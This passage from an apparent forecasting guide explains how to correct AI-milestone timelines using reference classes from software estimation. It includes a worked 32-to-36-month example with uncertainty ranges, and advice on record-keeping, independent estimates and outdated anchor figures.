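The evidence for this calculation is mixed. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, republished by InfoQ, Jørgensen concludes that estimates are more accurate when estimators can draw on similar projects, and recommends basing ranges on past errors. But Jørgensen's earlier review includes a study of 14 student projects in which teams with a database of past projects estimated no more accurately than teams without one. In the tutorial experiment by Buehler and colleagues, drawing on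 past experience removed the average bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate.

Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues point out two further problems. A correction that suits one kind of project may not suit another, even if both projects are bridges. Contractors who expect a 25% addition can also lower their estimates by 20%, which cancels it (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). An AI company that knows its audience will add a third to every timeline could likewise announce earlier dates.

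### Which class suits an AI milestone?

Several reference classes are plausible, and they give very different corrections. The table applies some of the time ratios from earlier sections to a forecast of 32 months.

| Reference class | Time ratio | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software schedules | 1.1 to 1.25 | 35 to 40 months |
| Cost trends in steadily improving technologies | About 1 | 32 months |
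| Quantitative predictions in AI 2027 | 1.33 | 43 months |
| The 2025 survey's forecast of AI company revenue | 0.6 | 19 months |

Past AI forecasts are the hardest reference class to use, though they seem the most natural, because there are few complete sets of questions with a common deadline and the recent results mostly reflect a single burst of progress.

Software projects offer many more cases, but they resemble only part of a typical milestone forecast. It is best to choose a reference class for each part according to how the forecaster estimated it. Technology trends suit an extrapolated time horizon, and software projects suit the work of turning the resulting system into a dependable product.

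### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know when AI will be able to do the work of one of its research teams. As in the earlier example, the trend reaches the required time horizon in 20 months, and the company then needs 12 months of integration work to make the system dependable.

We multiply the project part by 1.35, the middle of the usual 30–40% overrun in effort. This is cautious, because ordinary software schedules slip by less. The project is so short that adding about four months instead would make little difference.

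| Correction | Trend | Integration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 12 months | 32 months |
| Factor of 1.35 on the integration only | 20 months | 16 months | 36 months |
| Factor of 1.35 on everything | 27 months | 16 months | 43 months |

We choose 36 months. The total of 43 would stretch the trend for delays that it already includes.

The width of the range depends on how uncertain each part is. METR's different doubling times suggest that the trend part could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so we treat 13 to 30 months as its 80% range. For the integration part, we use the lognormal distribution from the example of competing teams, with a median of 1.35 and a sigma of 0.5, which gives an 80% range of about 9 to 31 months.

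If the two parts are independent, they are unlikely to both go very well or both go very badly, so adding their lower ends and their upper ends would make the total range too wide. Combining the full distributions gives a 90% range of about 24 to 61 months. The median is about 38 months, slightly more than 36, because medians don't add. The milestone still has roughly a 29% chance of arriving within the original 32 months.

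The correction moves the middle of the forecast later, but the range begins eight months before the uncorrected date. A company preparing for the milestone should therefore be ready for it to arrive early or late. If the same cause could speed up or slow down both parts, the range should be even wider.

A forecaster without these distributions can widen an intuitive range instead. If an expert gives a 90% range of 28 to 46 months around the corrected date of 36, making it 1.9 times as wide on a logarithmic scale gives about 22 to 57 months, close to the calculated range.

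Both ranges assume that the milestone will arrive. If there is a 10% chance that the trend stalls for decades, a 90% range that leaves 5% on each side has an upper end too late to be useful. Stating that chance separately is clearer than including it in the range.

### Which software practices carry over?

Keeping records is the easiest practice to copy, although software companies often neglect it. Jørgensen and colleagues examined more than 100 projects in six organizations. About 30% had ranges for individual activities, but only three had logged the actual effort in a form that allowed a comparison. An AI forecaster should save the original date, the range, the exact milestone and the version of any test. Scoring medians is already common, but there is no large set of scored AI ranges, so we can't say whether AI forecasters need to widen their ranges as much as software engineers do.

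Collecting estimates before people discuss them also makes sense. Shape of Code describes an experiment where 102 people estimated the number of animals in a picture, saw someone else's figure, and then estimated again. On average, they moved about 30% of the way towards the other figure. Discussion can still be useful afterwards. The 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project gave an average of 1,088 hours on their own, but their five teams averaged 1,548 hours after discussion. These results support independent first estimates in general, but they don't measure how much the practice improves forecasts of AI milestones.

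Combining methods worked fairly well in the 2007 review of software studies. No comparable set of AI results shows that averages beat the best single method, and the available methods are often not independent.

Avoiding anchors is harder, because forecasters need to know the current state of AI. The figure a survey supplies can be out of date. Epoch AI notes that the revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling these figures gives $14.1 billion and $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure can explain only part of the gap between the $16 billion forecast and the $30.4 billion result. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters also started from an outdated, lower score, yet the median forecast was too high.

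The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a similar problem. It told members that AI assisted with 2% of work hours, but a later version of the same research implied about 4.1%. Neither case is an experiment, so we don't know how much the old figures changed the answers. Survey organizers could test this by giving some respondents the current figure and others none. Until then, they can at least omit company targets and other people's forecasts from their questions and check that the starting figure is current.
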